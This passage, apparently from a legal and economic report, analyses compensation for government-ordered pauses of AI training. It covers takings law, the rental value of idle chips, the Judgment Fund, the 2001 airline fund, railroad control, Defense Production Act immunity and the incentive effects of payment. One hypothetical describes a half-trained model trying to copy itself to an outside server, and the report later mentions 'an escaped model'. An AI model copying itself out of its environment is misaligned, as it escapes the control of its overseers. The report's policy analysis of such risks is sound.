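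Judge Dyk objected that no Supreme Court decision had used the "normal duties" test. He also complained that the landlords in this case had never sought an injunction. They waited nearly a year while their losses grew and then asked for money. His worry is fair for pause orders too, because a company that expects to win compensation has some reason to let an illegal order run. But the company can't be sure of winning, and the other landlords, who challenged the ban in court, needed almost a year to get it lifted.

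The steel companies would probably fail even under *Darby*, because Congress had considered the very power Truman used and refused to grant it.

Whether a company could collect compensation for a pause in AI training would depend largely on how Congress wrote the law. Suppose a statute lets an agency stop training runs that pose "an imminent danger", and the agency honestly but wrongly decides that a run qualifies. The order is unlawful but authorized, so the company can sue to block it or sue for money. Suppose the statute also bars pauses longer than 30 days without a vote of Congress, and the agency keeps the order in force for 60. The second month violates an explicit prohibition, so it is probably unauthorized, and the company may collect nothing for it. A strict time limit would therefore make an injunction easier to get but compensation harder. Congress could keep compensation available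 by promising in the statute to pay for overlong orders.

If a President declares an emergency and orders a pause that no statute authorizes, the case is closest to *Youngstown*, and the company should try to block the order.

### Rent, rates of return and going concerns

If the company proves a taking, the court must set the compensation, which is usually the rent a willing tenant would have paid a willing owner.

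Rent leaves out the profit the owner expected to make from the property. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took a family's farmland for a weapons testing ground during World War I. The family had grown and canned corn there and couldn't restart the business elsewhere. The Supreme Court let the family keep the payment for the land but awarded nothing for the business. The Federal Circuit followed the same approach to a temporary loss in *Yuba Natural Resources v. United States* (1990). Federal officials had wrongly claimed the minerals under a California goldfield and stopped a company from mining them. The company received a fair rental value for the years it couldn't mine, but no lost profits.

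This is harsh, but profits depend on the owner's skill, on competitors and on luck. A judge estimating what an unfinished AI model would have earned would have to guess about all three.

Rent is a difficult measure for a restriction on use, since nobody rents a ban. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Atlanta devised a formula for this in *Wheeler v. City of Pleasant Grove*. An Alabama city had approved a 120-unit apartment complex and then, after residents protested, banned new apartments. The court treated the lost value as money the owners couldn't invest during the ban:

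payment = (value without the restriction − value with it) × annual rate of return × length in years

The project was worth $2.3 million with permission to build, and the land was worth $200,000 without it. The court assumed that a lender would have financed three quarters of the project, so the owners' share of the lost $2.1 million was $525,000. In 1990 the court finally awarded them 9.77 percent a year on that share for 14 months, which came to $59,841.

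*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) allowed more compensation. In 1942 the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and used it to wash soldiers' clothes for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that rent for the building and machines wasn't enough. Compensation also had to account for the laundry's going-concern value, the extra amount a buyer would pay for an established business with regular customers. An owner whose plant is taken permanently can usually move and try to keep its customers, but Kimball had to wait for its plant to be returned, so the Army had in effect taken its delivery routes during that time too.

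The decision could help an AI company a lot if a custody order shut down its service to existing customers. It would help much less under a stop order, because the company would keep serving customers with its finished models, and a model still in training has no customers yet.

The government also owes interest on any award for the delay, because the Constitution requires payment as of the date of the taking. The rate is often close to what Treasury securities pay.

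### The price of a 30-day pause

One hundred thousand chips idle for 30 days lose 72 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that is $216 million.

Actual rents vary a good deal. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100, an older but still common Nvidia chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions at smaller cloud companies, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports implied rents for newer chips in late November of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, though an implied price is weaker evidence than a signed lease.

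Colossus, the data center that xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, is a real example because it started with 100,000 H100s. The last two rows show the cost for a cluster of the same size with newer chips.

| Chips and price | Rent per hour | 100,000 chips for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions | $2.74 | $197 million |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | $254 million |
| B200, implied | $9.52 | $685 million |
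| B300, implied | $10.85 | $781 million |

Choosing between two measures of the same H100 market changes the valuation by $57 million. Valuing the newest cluster a week earlier would have added about $47 million, because the B300's price fell 5.7 percent in that week. The government's appraiser could cite The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, which describes a sudden oversupply of computing power. The company's appraiser would say that 100,000 connected chips are worth more than 100,000 separate ones, because only a connected cluster can train a very large model.

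An industry-wide pause would make the price harder to settle, because all the idle chips would come onto the rental market at once. In land cases, courts usually ignore changes in value that the government's own project caused. If they did the same here, they would use the rent from before the order.

The company also saves electricity by switching its chips off. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the H100s would use about 101 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days. At an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost $8 million, so the saving would reduce a $197 million award by about 4 percent.

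Compensation would fall much further if the order banned only training. A chip rents for about the same whatever the customer does with it, so its rental value would hardly fall, and the company might collect very little even after proving a taking. The $197 million is therefore close to a maximum for the chips in this example, and the company could recover it only if the order left them completely idle.

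The *Wheeler* formula gives a far lower figure. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and cables, is worth $30,000, so that the cluster is worth $3 billion. If the order made the whole cluster useless, a 10 percent return for 30 days would be $25 million, about an eighth of the market rent. Rent also has to cover the chips' monthly depreciation and running costs, which the formula leaves out. A court that applied *Wheeler* to chips without adding depreciation would badly undercompensate the owner.

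Even the full rent would probably be a small part of the company's loss. The next table adds some of the losses that just compensation normally leaves out. All the amounts except the market rent are based on assumptions.

| Loss from a 30-day pause | Amount | Normally compensable? |
|---|---|---|
| Market rent of 100,000 idle H100s | $197 million | Yes, if there was a taking |
| Extra rent owed to a cloud provider under an old contract at $4 an hour | $91 million | No |
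| Revenue from a new model that would bring in $12 billion a year | $1 billion | No |
| Replacing 20 researchers who leave, at $5 million each | $100 million | No |
| Lead over competitors | Hard to price | No |

Compensation at market rent favors companies that negotiated lower rates with their cloud providers before the emergency. A company that rents its chips still owes the provider during the pause, but the market value of the lost use is $197 million whatever rate it agreed to. At $4 an hour, the company would owe $288 million and bear the $91 million difference. At $2 an hour, it would owe $144 million and could come out $53 million ahead on the chips.

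The billion dollars of revenue may overstate the loss, because some customers will buy a month later and the company's costs must be subtracted from its sales. But if the following model arrives on its original date, the delayed one has a month less on the market, and the company loses that month's sales. Its lost lead over competitors could be worth even more than those sales.

The company would also have to wait for its money. If it were paid the $197 million after eight years, with 4 percent interest compounded annually, it would receive $270 million. An investor who expected 20 percent a year would have wanted about $850 million by then.

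### Who pays the judgment

The money for a successful claim would almost certainly come from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that Congress created in 1956 with no fixed balance or annual limit. Before then, Congress had to vote money for awards against the government, which took up much of its time and delayed payment to the winners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Judgment Fund*. At first the Fund covered only judgments up to $100,000. If the gold mine owners had won their tens of millions in 1958, Congress would still have had to approve the payment. Congress later removed the cap.

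The Treasury pays an award from the Fund if four conditions hold: the award is for money, it is final and can no longer be appealed, it comes from a claim that a court decided or could have decided, and no other federal money is legally available to pay it. The Treasury doesn't reconsider whether the company deserved to win. The Fund can also pay settlements that the Justice Department negotiates, so a case over a pause could end without a trial.

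The company can't apply for the money because only a federal official may submit the request. After years of litigation, processing the request usually takes only two weeks, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The amount field on the online form holds only ten characters, so officials have to split any payment of $100 million or more. The award for the 100,000 H100s would be submitted as two claims.

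The agency that ordered the pause would not have to pay the Fund back. Agencies must reimburse it in only two kinds of cases, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026) and the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *When must an agency reimburse the Judgment Fund?* (2025). The first is disputes with government contractors under the Contract Disputes Act. The second is discrimination against federal employees and retaliation against whistleblowers, under the No FEAR Act of 2002. Congress wanted the No FEAR Act to make agencies more accountable for their violations, according to *The Judgment Fund* (2008), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Congress has not required reimbursement for takings, and whether it should depends on how officials respond to costs in their own budgets.

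The contract exception could matter to AI companies that sell to the government. Suppose a company supplied models to the Defense Department under a contract that let the department suspend work but required it to cover the cost. The money for a successful claim under that contract would ultimately come out of the department's own budget, whereas the money for a successful takings claim over the same pause would not.

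The form of a government takeover can also determine who pays. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Judgment Fund cannot pay land condemnation judgments, which result when the government itself goes to court to buy property. An agency that openly condemned a data center's land would therefore need its own money. If it instead took control under an emergency order and waited for the owner to sue, the Fund would probably pay.

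Congress could also create a special account to compensate companies for pauses, but that could leave them worse off if the account was too small. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Judgment Fund*, the Fund is unavailable for an award that has another source of money, even if that source can't cover the full amount. Suppose the account held $500 million and was the designated source for a $685 million award. The company could not collect the remaining $185 million from the Judgment Fund, and the agency would have to ask Congress for it.

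## Compensation and indemnity schemes written into statutes

Congress can set whatever limits it likes on payments that the Constitution doesn't require, such as those it promises to poultry farmers. It has written several such payment schemes for industries that the government closed or took over in an emergency. It wrote none of them with AI in mind, and they would treat the same paused training run very differently.

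### The airline fund of 2001

At 9:25 a.m. on September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded all civilian flights in the United States. It lifted the order at most airports three days later. A takings claim over those three days would almost certainly have failed, but a statute enacted on September 22 gave the airlines $5 billion in compensation.

The U.S. Congress' *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) paid airlines for direct losses from the grounding order and any order that renewed it. It also paid for the extra losses that the September 11 attacks caused up to December 31, when many people were afraid to fly. An airline could not claim losses it would have had even without the attacks. The act also offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, on condition that borrowers froze the pay of their best-paid staff for two years.

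Congress limited what each airline could collect:

payment = the smaller of (proven losses) and (fund × the airline's share of industry capacity)

The fund for passenger airlines was $4.5 billion, and an airline's share was its percentage of all the seat miles flown in August 2001. (A seat mile is one seat, occupied or empty, flown one mile.) The fund for cargo airlines was $500 million, and an airline's share depended on how much freight it carried, in tons, and how far. A passenger airline with 10 percent of the seat miles could therefore collect its losses only up to $450 million. It would get $300 million if it lost $300 million, but $450 million if it lost $600 million. Since the shares were based on figures for the months before the attacks, no airline could raise its share by changing its schedule afterwards.

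The airlines had received $3.8 billion by the end of 2001, when a company with a contested takings claim would still have been waiting for its first hearing. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Air Carrier Compensation Claims* (2003) records that the department sent out draft guidance on the day the President signed the act and authorized $2.3 billion within six days. It first paid half of each airline's estimated compensation, then brought the total to 85 percent in a second round. It paid the rest after the airline had closed its books for the year and an outside accountant had checked the claim.

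Most of the airlines didn't recover all their losses. According to GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2003), the 14 largest claimed $5.6 billion and received $4.1 billion, or 73 percent. Of the 448 applicants that got money, 355 had lost more than their share of the fund, so they received only that share. The other 93 had lost less than their share and recovered all their allowable losses. This left $363 million unspent, but the act didn't let the department give it to the airlines that were still short.

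The formula saved time as well as money. After a large airline filed its final application, the department took an average of 16 days to settle the amount if the airline's losses reached its share under the formula, and 128 days if the department had to calculate the actual loss.

Seat miles were a poor measure for some businesses. An air ambulance or a sightseeing helicopter carries few seats over short distances, so its share was tiny however badly the grounding had hurt it. Two months later Congress let the department reserve part of the money for such operators (Federal Register, 2002). A fund for AI companies that used the number of chips as its measure would have the same problem. A small company with one large run on rented chips might lose everything in a pause, while a large company with many more chips kept serving customers.

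### Forecasts, windfalls and overpayment

The department measured each airline's loss by comparing its actual results with those it had forecast before September 11. This method favored airlines with optimistic forecasts, as GAO (2004) pointed out in a review of whether similar airlines could receive different amounts.

The department's Inspector General examined claims from 19 smaller airlines, totaling $149 million. Only three airlines could support their claims, and the auditors recommended cutting $45.9 million, nearly a third of the total. The department had requested 16 of the reviews because it had questions about the claims, so the industry as a whole was probably more careful than these 19.

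One of the 19 raised its "pre-September 11" revenue forecast by $3 million in November. Another said it had accidentally destroyed the papers behind its forecast. A third had forecast operating income of $4.0 million for the last quarter of 2001 but earned $1.7 million, the same as in that quarter of 2000. It's hard to see what the attacks had cost this airline, but the department at first declined to take back the $2.4 million it had paid the airline. Other airlines claimed for bankruptcy costs and for debts their partners had run up before the attacks. Even the seat-mile formula needed checking, because a helicopter operator had overstated its seat miles by 19 percent.

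FedEx had the longest dispute with the department, which initially paid it about $101 million based on early estimates. The department later put FedEx's losses at just under $72 million and, according to TTNews' *DOT Orders FedEx to Repay $29 Million*, demanded the difference back. FedEx thought it was owed $119 million.

Some cargo airlines did better than expected that autumn because the military was shipping more and freight that used to travel on passenger flights had to move another way. The department subtracted those gains from what a company had lost during the grounding. In the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. Norman Y. Mineta* (2004), five cargo carriers argued that Congress had promised to pay for the grounding separately. The court thought it "simply implausible" that Congress meant to pay companies that had gained more than they lost.

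FedEx also objected to how the department treated savings. Suppose a company forecast $100 million in revenue and $90 million in costs, and ended up with $80 million of each. Its profit is $10 million below forecast. If $4 million of the lower costs had nothing to do with the attacks, the company can argue that the attacks cost it $14 million. The department rejected this argument by default but allowed it where a company had good evidence, and accepted it for some of FedEx's savings. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Federal Express Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (2006). It called estimating these losses "inherently inaccurate", since nobody can know how a company would have done without the September 11 attacks.

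FedEx had little basis for its appeal. The act required an airline to prove its losses "to the satisfaction of the President", and the judges read this as giving officials broad discretion. An AI company should be wary of a compensation scheme that contains those words.

Forecasts would cause much more trouble in AI, because AI companies grow so fast. Suppose a company took in $1 billion in the month before a six-month pause. Without the pause, it would have taken in $7.1 billion over the six months if its revenue grew by 5 percent a month, or $8.5 billion if it grew by 10 percent. Both forecasts might look reasonable, and they differ by more than $1.3 billion.

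An AI company would also have trouble claiming for chips that went out of date while they sat idle. The airlines had a similar problem with planes that suddenly lost value. The department excluded about $2 billion of these losses because it reasoned that the airlines couldn't show that the attacks had caused the whole drop in value, or that they had fully realized the loss by December 31.

The same deadline would affect broken contracts. Rent that a paused company owed its cloud provider would count, because it fell due during the pause and reduced the company's profit. But if a customer sued over a delayed model and won two years later, the company would probably get nothing toward the damages, because the airline rules generally excluded losses not borne by the end of the period.

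### Section 706 and communications networks

Congress passed the airline act after the emergency, but Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 provides for compensation in advance, though its scope is narrow. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47*, once there is a war or a threat of war, the President can close any "facility or station for wire communication", have its equipment removed, or let a government department use or control it. For radio stations, a disaster or another national emergency is enough.

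The section provides just compensation for "use or control" but doesn't mention payment for closing a facility. An owner would have a statutory right to money if the government ran its network, but if the government only shut the network down, the owner would have to bring a takings claim and would probably lose. For an AI company, the equivalent distinction is between a custody order and a stop order.

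The President decides how much compensation is due and asks Congress to appropriate it. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. Suppose the President offers $200 million and the owner thinks $260 million is right. The owner can take the $200 million, or take $150 million and sue for another $110 million. Suing means waiting years for $50 million the owner could have had at once, in the hope of winning $60 million more. Many owners would accept the offer, but one with a strong case might still sue.

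Congress has used this arrangement elsewhere with different percentages. Under a 1941 law on requisitioned property, an owner who sued received 50 percent (U.S. Congress), and under the Atomic Energy Act the figure is 75 percent (U.S. Code (2010)). All of these schemes are better for the owner than an ordinary takings suit, which pays nothing until the case ends.

Section 706 probably could not be used to stop training in a data center. The Communications Act's definition of wire communication includes supporting equipment and services, so the government could argue that it covers a data center's cables and routers. But training is computation, and most of it happens inside the building. Cutting the outside lines would stop a training run only if it were spread over several sites. Otherwise, customers would lose access, but training would continue on data already in the building.

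Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* quotes a Senate committee that considered a similar question in 2010. The committee thought the President could shut down a network, but was not sure the President could direct a company outside the communications sector, such as a power plant, to protect its own systems. An AI company during a training run looks more like the power plant, because it uses a network but is not in the communications business.

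The radio provisions don't help much either. AI chips leak some radio noise, and the provisions let the President close a device that emits electromagnetic radiation within a wide range of frequencies, but only if the device is suitable as a navigational aid from more than five miles away.

In *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Matthew Conaty worries that the section could be read more broadly. It doesn't define "war", and most of the court decisions are about a century old and defer heavily to the President. Conaty thinks a President could abuse the power to prioritize some messages over others, for instance by slowing the data centers behind unfriendly websites. Courts that defer this much might also accept an order to close a data center, but the section would not compensate the owner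 for the closure.

The government has already used another emergency law, the Federal Power Act, to control equipment at data centers. On May 18, 2026, the Energy Secretary authorized PJM, which runs the power grid across much of the eastern United States, to make data centers run their backup generators as a last resort before or during rolling blackouts (Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026)). If the affected companies can't agree on what they owe one another, the Act lets regulators set the compensation. The Treasury doesn't pay any of it, and the order applies to generators rather than chips.

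### The railroads' guaranteed income

The most generous scheme came out of World War I. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads on December 28, 1917, after freight backed up badly at the eastern ports. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 let the government guarantee each railroad a yearly payment of up to its average operating income for the three years ending in June 1917. The government kept anything the railroad earned above the guaranteed amount under federal control and made up any shortfall.

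A railroad that hadn't agreed on its compensation could still collect up to 90 percent of what the government estimated it was due. Three referees heard the dispute, which could then go to the Court of Claims. By the time the government gave the railroads back in March 1920, it had lost more than $1 billion, largely because it had raised wages faster than fares and freight rates.

Past income was a fair guide for a railroad, whose business changed slowly, but it would be nearly useless for a young AI company. A company that lost $3 billion in the first year and $1 billion in the second, then earned $4 billion in the third, would have an average income of zero, so the guarantee would pay nothing just as the business had become valuable. Congress could base the guarantee on the latest quarter alone, but a company can make a single quarter look better than it was.

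Under the railroad scheme, the government ran the trains, so shippers and passengers with complaints about service in those years had to bring their claims against the government instead of the railroad companies. A custody order on the same model would relieve an AI company of customers' claims over late models. The company would still owe rent on leased chips, but it would have a guaranteed income to pay it from.

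### Immunity for obeying an order

Other statutes deal with claims that outsiders bring against a company. Suppose an AI company has promised a bank a custom model by June 1, and a 60-day pause makes the model late. The bank sues for breach of contract, and the company also owes a cloud provider for chips it can't use.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act would probably defeat the bank's claim if the government ordered the pause under that act. It protects a company from damages for complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid (U.S. Code). It doesn't cover orders under other laws, so it would not have applied to the Anthropic directive of June 2026, which was issued under export control law. A new AI statute would need its own protection for companies that comply.

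A President might try to use the Defense Production Act to pause AI training. According to a 2026 Lawfare analysis of the act's powers over an AI company, the act lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. The War Production Board used a similar wartime power to close the gold mines. It is unclear whether a court would let a President use the allocation power to withhold chips from everyone.

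The best-known case on section 707 came out of the Vietnam War. Eastern Air Lines had ordered about a hundred jets from McDonnell Douglas, and most of them came late because military orders went first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. In 1976 a federal appeals court threw out the award, partly because section 707 can protect a manufacturer that complies with informal government requests as well as formal orders. This might help an AI company that paused because officials informally asked it to, provided the officials were relying on the act.

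The cloud provider's bill is harder to avoid. An order to stop training doesn't prevent the company from paying rent, so the company would struggle to argue that it failed to pay because it obeyed the order. To be excused from paying, it would need a clause in the lease. Many commercial contracts excuse a party that a government order prevents from performing, so the bank might have lost its suit even without section 707.

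Immunity moves the loss to someone else. The bank goes without its model and without damages, and the Treasury pays neither party.

Under the Defense Production Act, the government required chemical companies to produce Agent Orange, a herbicide the military sprayed in Vietnam. Veterans later sued the companies over their illnesses, and the companies settled for $180 million in 1984. Two of them asked the government to repay their costs. The U.S. Supreme Court (1996) refused in *Hercules v. United States*, holding that section 707 gives a company immunity, which is a defense when others sue it, but not indemnity, which would commit the government to reimburse it. The Justice Department had also argued that section 707 protects a company only from customers whose orders the government pushed back. Even on that narrow reading, section 707 would protect an AI company from the bank's claim if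 a court treated a pause like a priority order, but not from a claim by someone the company's product had injured.

### Indemnities for dangerous work

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets defense agencies promise to reimburse a contractor for "unusually hazardous" risks. The agency has to name the risk in the contract. The standard clause covers outsiders' claims for death, injury and property damage, and some damage to the contractor's own property, but not lost profit. The clause usually has no dollar limit. The contractor gets nothing if its senior managers caused the loss through willful misconduct or bad faith.

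The bank's claim wouldn't fit, because a late model hasn't injured anyone or damaged any property. The cloud bill wouldn't fit either. But the same law lets an agency change a defense contract in the contractor's favor when the government's own action has made the contractor lose money on it. An AI company with a large Pentagon contract could ask for such a change after a pause. The agency could refuse, and the company would have little recourse.

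The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each reactor owner to buy $500 million of insurance against nuclear accidents at its site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what further help victims need. Most of this money would come from insurers and other nuclear companies, although people often describe the act as a government guarantee.

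The Price-Anderson Act can compensate outsiders quickly. Within days of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers were covering evacuated families' living costs. But the act doesn't pay for the plant. Regulators kept the undamaged reactor next door shut until October 1985, and the act paid nothing for those six and a half years. A version of the act for AI might compensate people harmed by an escaped model, but the paused company would still have to pay its bank and cloud provider.

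| Scheme | Trigger | What it covers | Limit | Who pays | Speed and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fund (2001) | Grounding order and the attacks | Airlines' own losses to the end of 2001 | Proven loss or capacity share; $5 billion in total | Treasury | First money within weeks; appeal to the department, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Section 706 | War or threat of war; other emergencies for radio | Government use or control of a network | Just compensation | Treasury, after Congress votes the money | 75% while the owner sues |
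| Federal Control Act (1918) | Takeover of the railroads | Railroads' income | Three-year average | Treasury, after railroad earnings | Up to 90% during a dispute; referees, then the Court of Claims |
| Section 707 | Order under the Defense Production Act | Claims over delayed orders, and perhaps others | No dollar limit | Nobody; the claimant bears the loss | The company raises it as a defense when sued |
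| Public Law 85-804 | Hazard named in a government contract | Injury and property claims; some contractor property | Usually none | The agency | After the loss; contract dispute process |
| Price-Anderson | Nuclear accident | Outsiders' injury and property claims | About $16 billion | Insurers, then reactor owners | Emergency payments within days; federal court |

### Proposals for AI companies

It is unclear whether anyone in the United States or abroad has drafted a scheme to compensate or indemnify AI companies for an ordered pause. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill doesn't mention one, and Musser suggests arbitration only for companies that have to disclose trade secrets. Proposals to adapt Price-Anderson to AI deal with harm to outsiders.

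The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it includes no fund for the company's losses. The power applies to models already on the market, so it resembles the Anthropic directive more than an order to pause training.

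## How promised payment changes what AI companies do

If Congress promised to pay for the losses a pause order caused, AI companies would know about the promise years before any emergency. The promise could change which training runs they start, how carefully they conduct them and what they tell officials. Legal scholars and economists have argued about such effects since the 1960s, mostly in cases about land. The best evidence on how people respond to payment comes from farms.

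### Demoralization costs and settlement costs

Frank Michelman, a law professor, made one of the best-known arguments for compensation in a 1967 article in the Harvard Law Review. He asked when a government should pay people whom a worthwhile measure has made worse off, and he compared two costs:

- *Settlement costs* are the time, effort and money it takes to work out who should get what. They include the cost of dealing with everyone else whose claim looks much the same.
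- *Demoralization costs* are the harm from refusing to pay. They include the distress of the losers and their sympathizers. They also include the production that society loses because these people, and onlookers who fear the same treatment, work and invest less.

The payment itself doesn't count as a cost, since it only moves money from taxpayers to the owner. The government should pay if demoralization costs exceed settlement costs. If each of these costs exceeds the measure's net benefit, the government should drop the measure.

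Suppose a pause order has a net benefit of $1 billion, settling the claims would cost $50 million, and refusing to pay would lead companies to cancel investments worth $200 million to society. The government should then pay. If the order instead covered thousands of small companies with poor records, and settling their claims cost $300 million, the government should refuse to pay. The pause is worth ordering in both cases.

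Michelman offered an explanation for why a loss that the government causes would demoralize people more than a flood does. He said people can adjust to random bad luck and insure against it, but stay on edge and spend energy defending themselves if a majority can choose to exploit them. He presented this as an assumption that seems to underlie the usual practice of compensation, and didn't claim to have proved it.

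A single company under a stop order has a fairly good claim by Michelman's standards. Its loss is distinct from everyone else's, and part of it, the rent on idle chips, has a market price. The claim is weaker under an industry-wide order, because stopping the other companies gives each one some protection. Michelman also asked whether the losers had enough political influence to win concessions while the government was drafting the measure. Large AI companies have much more influence than the owner of a vacant lot.

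### Compliance, reporting and lawsuits

Payment could make a company comply faster. A company that loses $4.8 million for each day of a pause has a reason to ask for another day before stopping, or to argue that what it is doing isn't really training. It has less reason if someone else covers the loss. But a large enough fine would have the same effect, and companies often obey without either. Anthropic cut off more customers than the June 2026 directive required, with no known promise of payment, though that was a single case and didn't involve stopping a training run.

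Payment might matter more for dangers that officials don't know about. Suppose engineers notice that a half-trained model has tried to copy itself to an outside server. If the company reports this, officials will pause the run and the company will lose $100 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 30 percent chance that officials will find out anyway, pause the run and fine the company $50 million. The table shows the company's average cost for each choice, in millions of dollars.

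| Payment promised | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 45 |
| 70 for any pause | 30 | 24 |
| 70, only if the company reported the danger | 30 | 45 |
| 14, only if the company reported the danger | 86 | 45 |

Paying for every pause isn't quite enough to persuade this company to report, because the payment also reduces its losses if officials catch it. Payment works here only if it is large and the company loses it by keeping quiet. The 14 in the last row is roughly the share of a company's loss that market rent covered in the earlier example of 100,000 idle chips, and paying that share makes little difference.

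With a fine of $250 million, the company would report the danger even without payment, since keeping quiet would cost it $105 million on average. But if the chance of detection were only 5 percent, the fine would have to exceed $1.9 billion. Payment is therefore most useful for dangers that only the company can see. The example leaves out the company's fear of an accident, which might be enough to make it report.

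Landowners have a similar reason to hide information. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, a survey of the economic research, warn that the threat of restrictions without compensation can lead owners to cut down a forest before officials declare it a habitat, or to conceal an endangered species. An AI company might likewise rush to finish a training run before a pause law took effect, or avoid a test whose result it would have to report.

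A company that expects payment has less reason to challenge the order but a new reason to dispute the amount. FedEx sued twice over its share of the airline fund, though its planes had been flying again for years by then. Disputes over payment can wait, unlike disputes over whether to stop a dangerous training run.

Promised payment may also encourage dishonest claims. According to *Economic Implications of Takings*, an article in the Vermont Law Review, people in fields where compensation is normal, such as farming, misstate what they had expected to earn and maneuver to get paid. An AI company could easily do this, because nobody can check a forecast of what an unfinished model would have earned.

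### Runs that start only because someone else will pay

*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) makes the main economic argument against compensation. It showed that if an owner's choices don't affect whether the government takes the land, paying nothing is efficient and paying in full is not. An owner who expects full payment will put up an expensive building where a highway may soon go, because they lose nothing if the government knocks it down.

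The same thing could happen with a training run. Suppose a run costs 100 and earns 160 if the company finishes it but nothing if officials pause it, and there is a 50 percent chance of a pause. Without compensation, the company would earn 80 on average, a loss of 20, so it doesn't start the run. If the government promises to replace the whole 160, the company makes a profit of 60 whether or not the run is paused, so it starts.

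The promise doesn't make the run more worthwhile. Taxpayers pay 80 on average (half of 160), so they and the company together still lose 20. This is true even if officials are wrong to order the pause. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, points out that a building in the path of a highway loses its value whether or not the highway was a good idea. Likewise, money spent on the run is wasted if the pause is coming anyway.

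Smaller payments have smaller effects:

| Payment if officials pause the run | Company's expected result | Does it start? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | No |
| 23 (about a seventh of lost earnings) | −8.5 | No |
| 100 (the cost of the run) | +30 | Yes |
| 160 (all lost earnings) | +60 | Yes |

Any payment above 40 would make the company start. Just compensation, which normally excludes lost profits, might well fall below that. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to a generous indemnity than to what the Constitution requires.

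The example also assumes an unusually high risk. With the same costs and earnings, the company would start the run without a promise of payment unless the chance of a pause was above 37.5 percent. A short pause wouldn't eliminate all the earnings either. If a paused run still earned 120 after a delay, the company could expect a profit of 40 without the promise. For a typical run and a pause of a few weeks, a promise of payment probably wouldn't change the decision to start.

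Promised payment could do more damage to the company's precautions. Blume and colleagues found that when owners' choices affect whether the government acts, neither full payment nor none is generally efficient, because of moral hazard. Suppose a pause would cost the company 160, and spending 10 on better security and testing would cut the chance of a pause from 20 percent to 5 percent. Without compensation, the precautions would save the company 24 on average (15 percent of 160), so they are worthwhile. With full compensation, they would save it nothing. A company that cared only about money would then skip them, which would save it 10 but cost taxpayers 24 more on average.

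If the payment were only 23, the precautions would still save the company about 21, so it would buy them. A payment near market rent therefore does little to discourage precautions here, but it was also too small to make the company in the earlier example report a danger.

Full payment could even make a company want a pause. If a training run has gone badly and the company now expects it to earn 90, it would prefer a payment based on the original forecast of 160. The company might then exaggerate a danger to get a pause ordered.

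Not every economist accepts that compensation leads to overinvestment. *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli 2007) presents a model in which the compensation rule doesn't affect how much landowners invest. But the landowners in the model also authorize the government to acquire the land. The result probably doesn't carry over to AI companies, because they wouldn't decide how often officials paused training, and taxpayers would cover nearly all of the compensation.

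### Private insurance instead of public payment

A company that wants protection against pauses could in principle buy insurance. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about government action is much like any other uncertainty, which society usually leaves to markets. In a later article, he compared it to the risk of flooding. Flood insurance costs more for a bigger house by the river, so the premium discourages careless building, while free government relief removes that discouragement.

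An insurer could treat training runs the same way. It could charge more for a run with weak security, inspect the data center, and refuse to cover a company that skipped its tests. If the government paid half of every loss, the company and its insurer would ignore that half when they set the terms, and the company would take on too much risk.

Kaplow also stresses that large companies with many shareholders hardly need insurance. An investor with a small stake in a paused company may own shares in its rivals, which could gain from the pause. This argument is strong for the biggest AI companies, but it doesn't apply to a start-up whose founders have most of their wealth in one training run.

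An obvious objection is that nobody sells this insurance. Masur and Nash (New York University Law Review, 2010) conclude that private insurers can't provide adequate cover against legal change because they can't price it, so governments have to provide any relief. Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard, notes that Blume and Rubinfeld had also observed earlier that insurance against takings didn't exist. Ordinary business interruption insurance wouldn't help much either, because it usually requires physical damage to property, and a stop order causes none.

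Insurers would struggle to cover emergency pauses. To cover a $1 billion loss, an insurer would need to charge about $10 million a year if it expected one such pause in a century, and $50 million if it expected one in 20 years, before adding its own costs. It would have no record of past pauses to help it choose between those estimates. An industry-wide order would also require insurers to pay out on every policy at once.

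The companies most eager to buy insurance against a pause might be those alarmed by their own test results. Kaplow thinks this problem, called adverse selection, is usually minor for legal changes because most new rules apply to everybody. He makes an exception for hazardous products, whose makers may know more about hidden dangers than any insurer. A half-trained AI model fits that description well. Kaplow suggests that compulsory insurance might help in such cases, since safer companies couldn't drop out.

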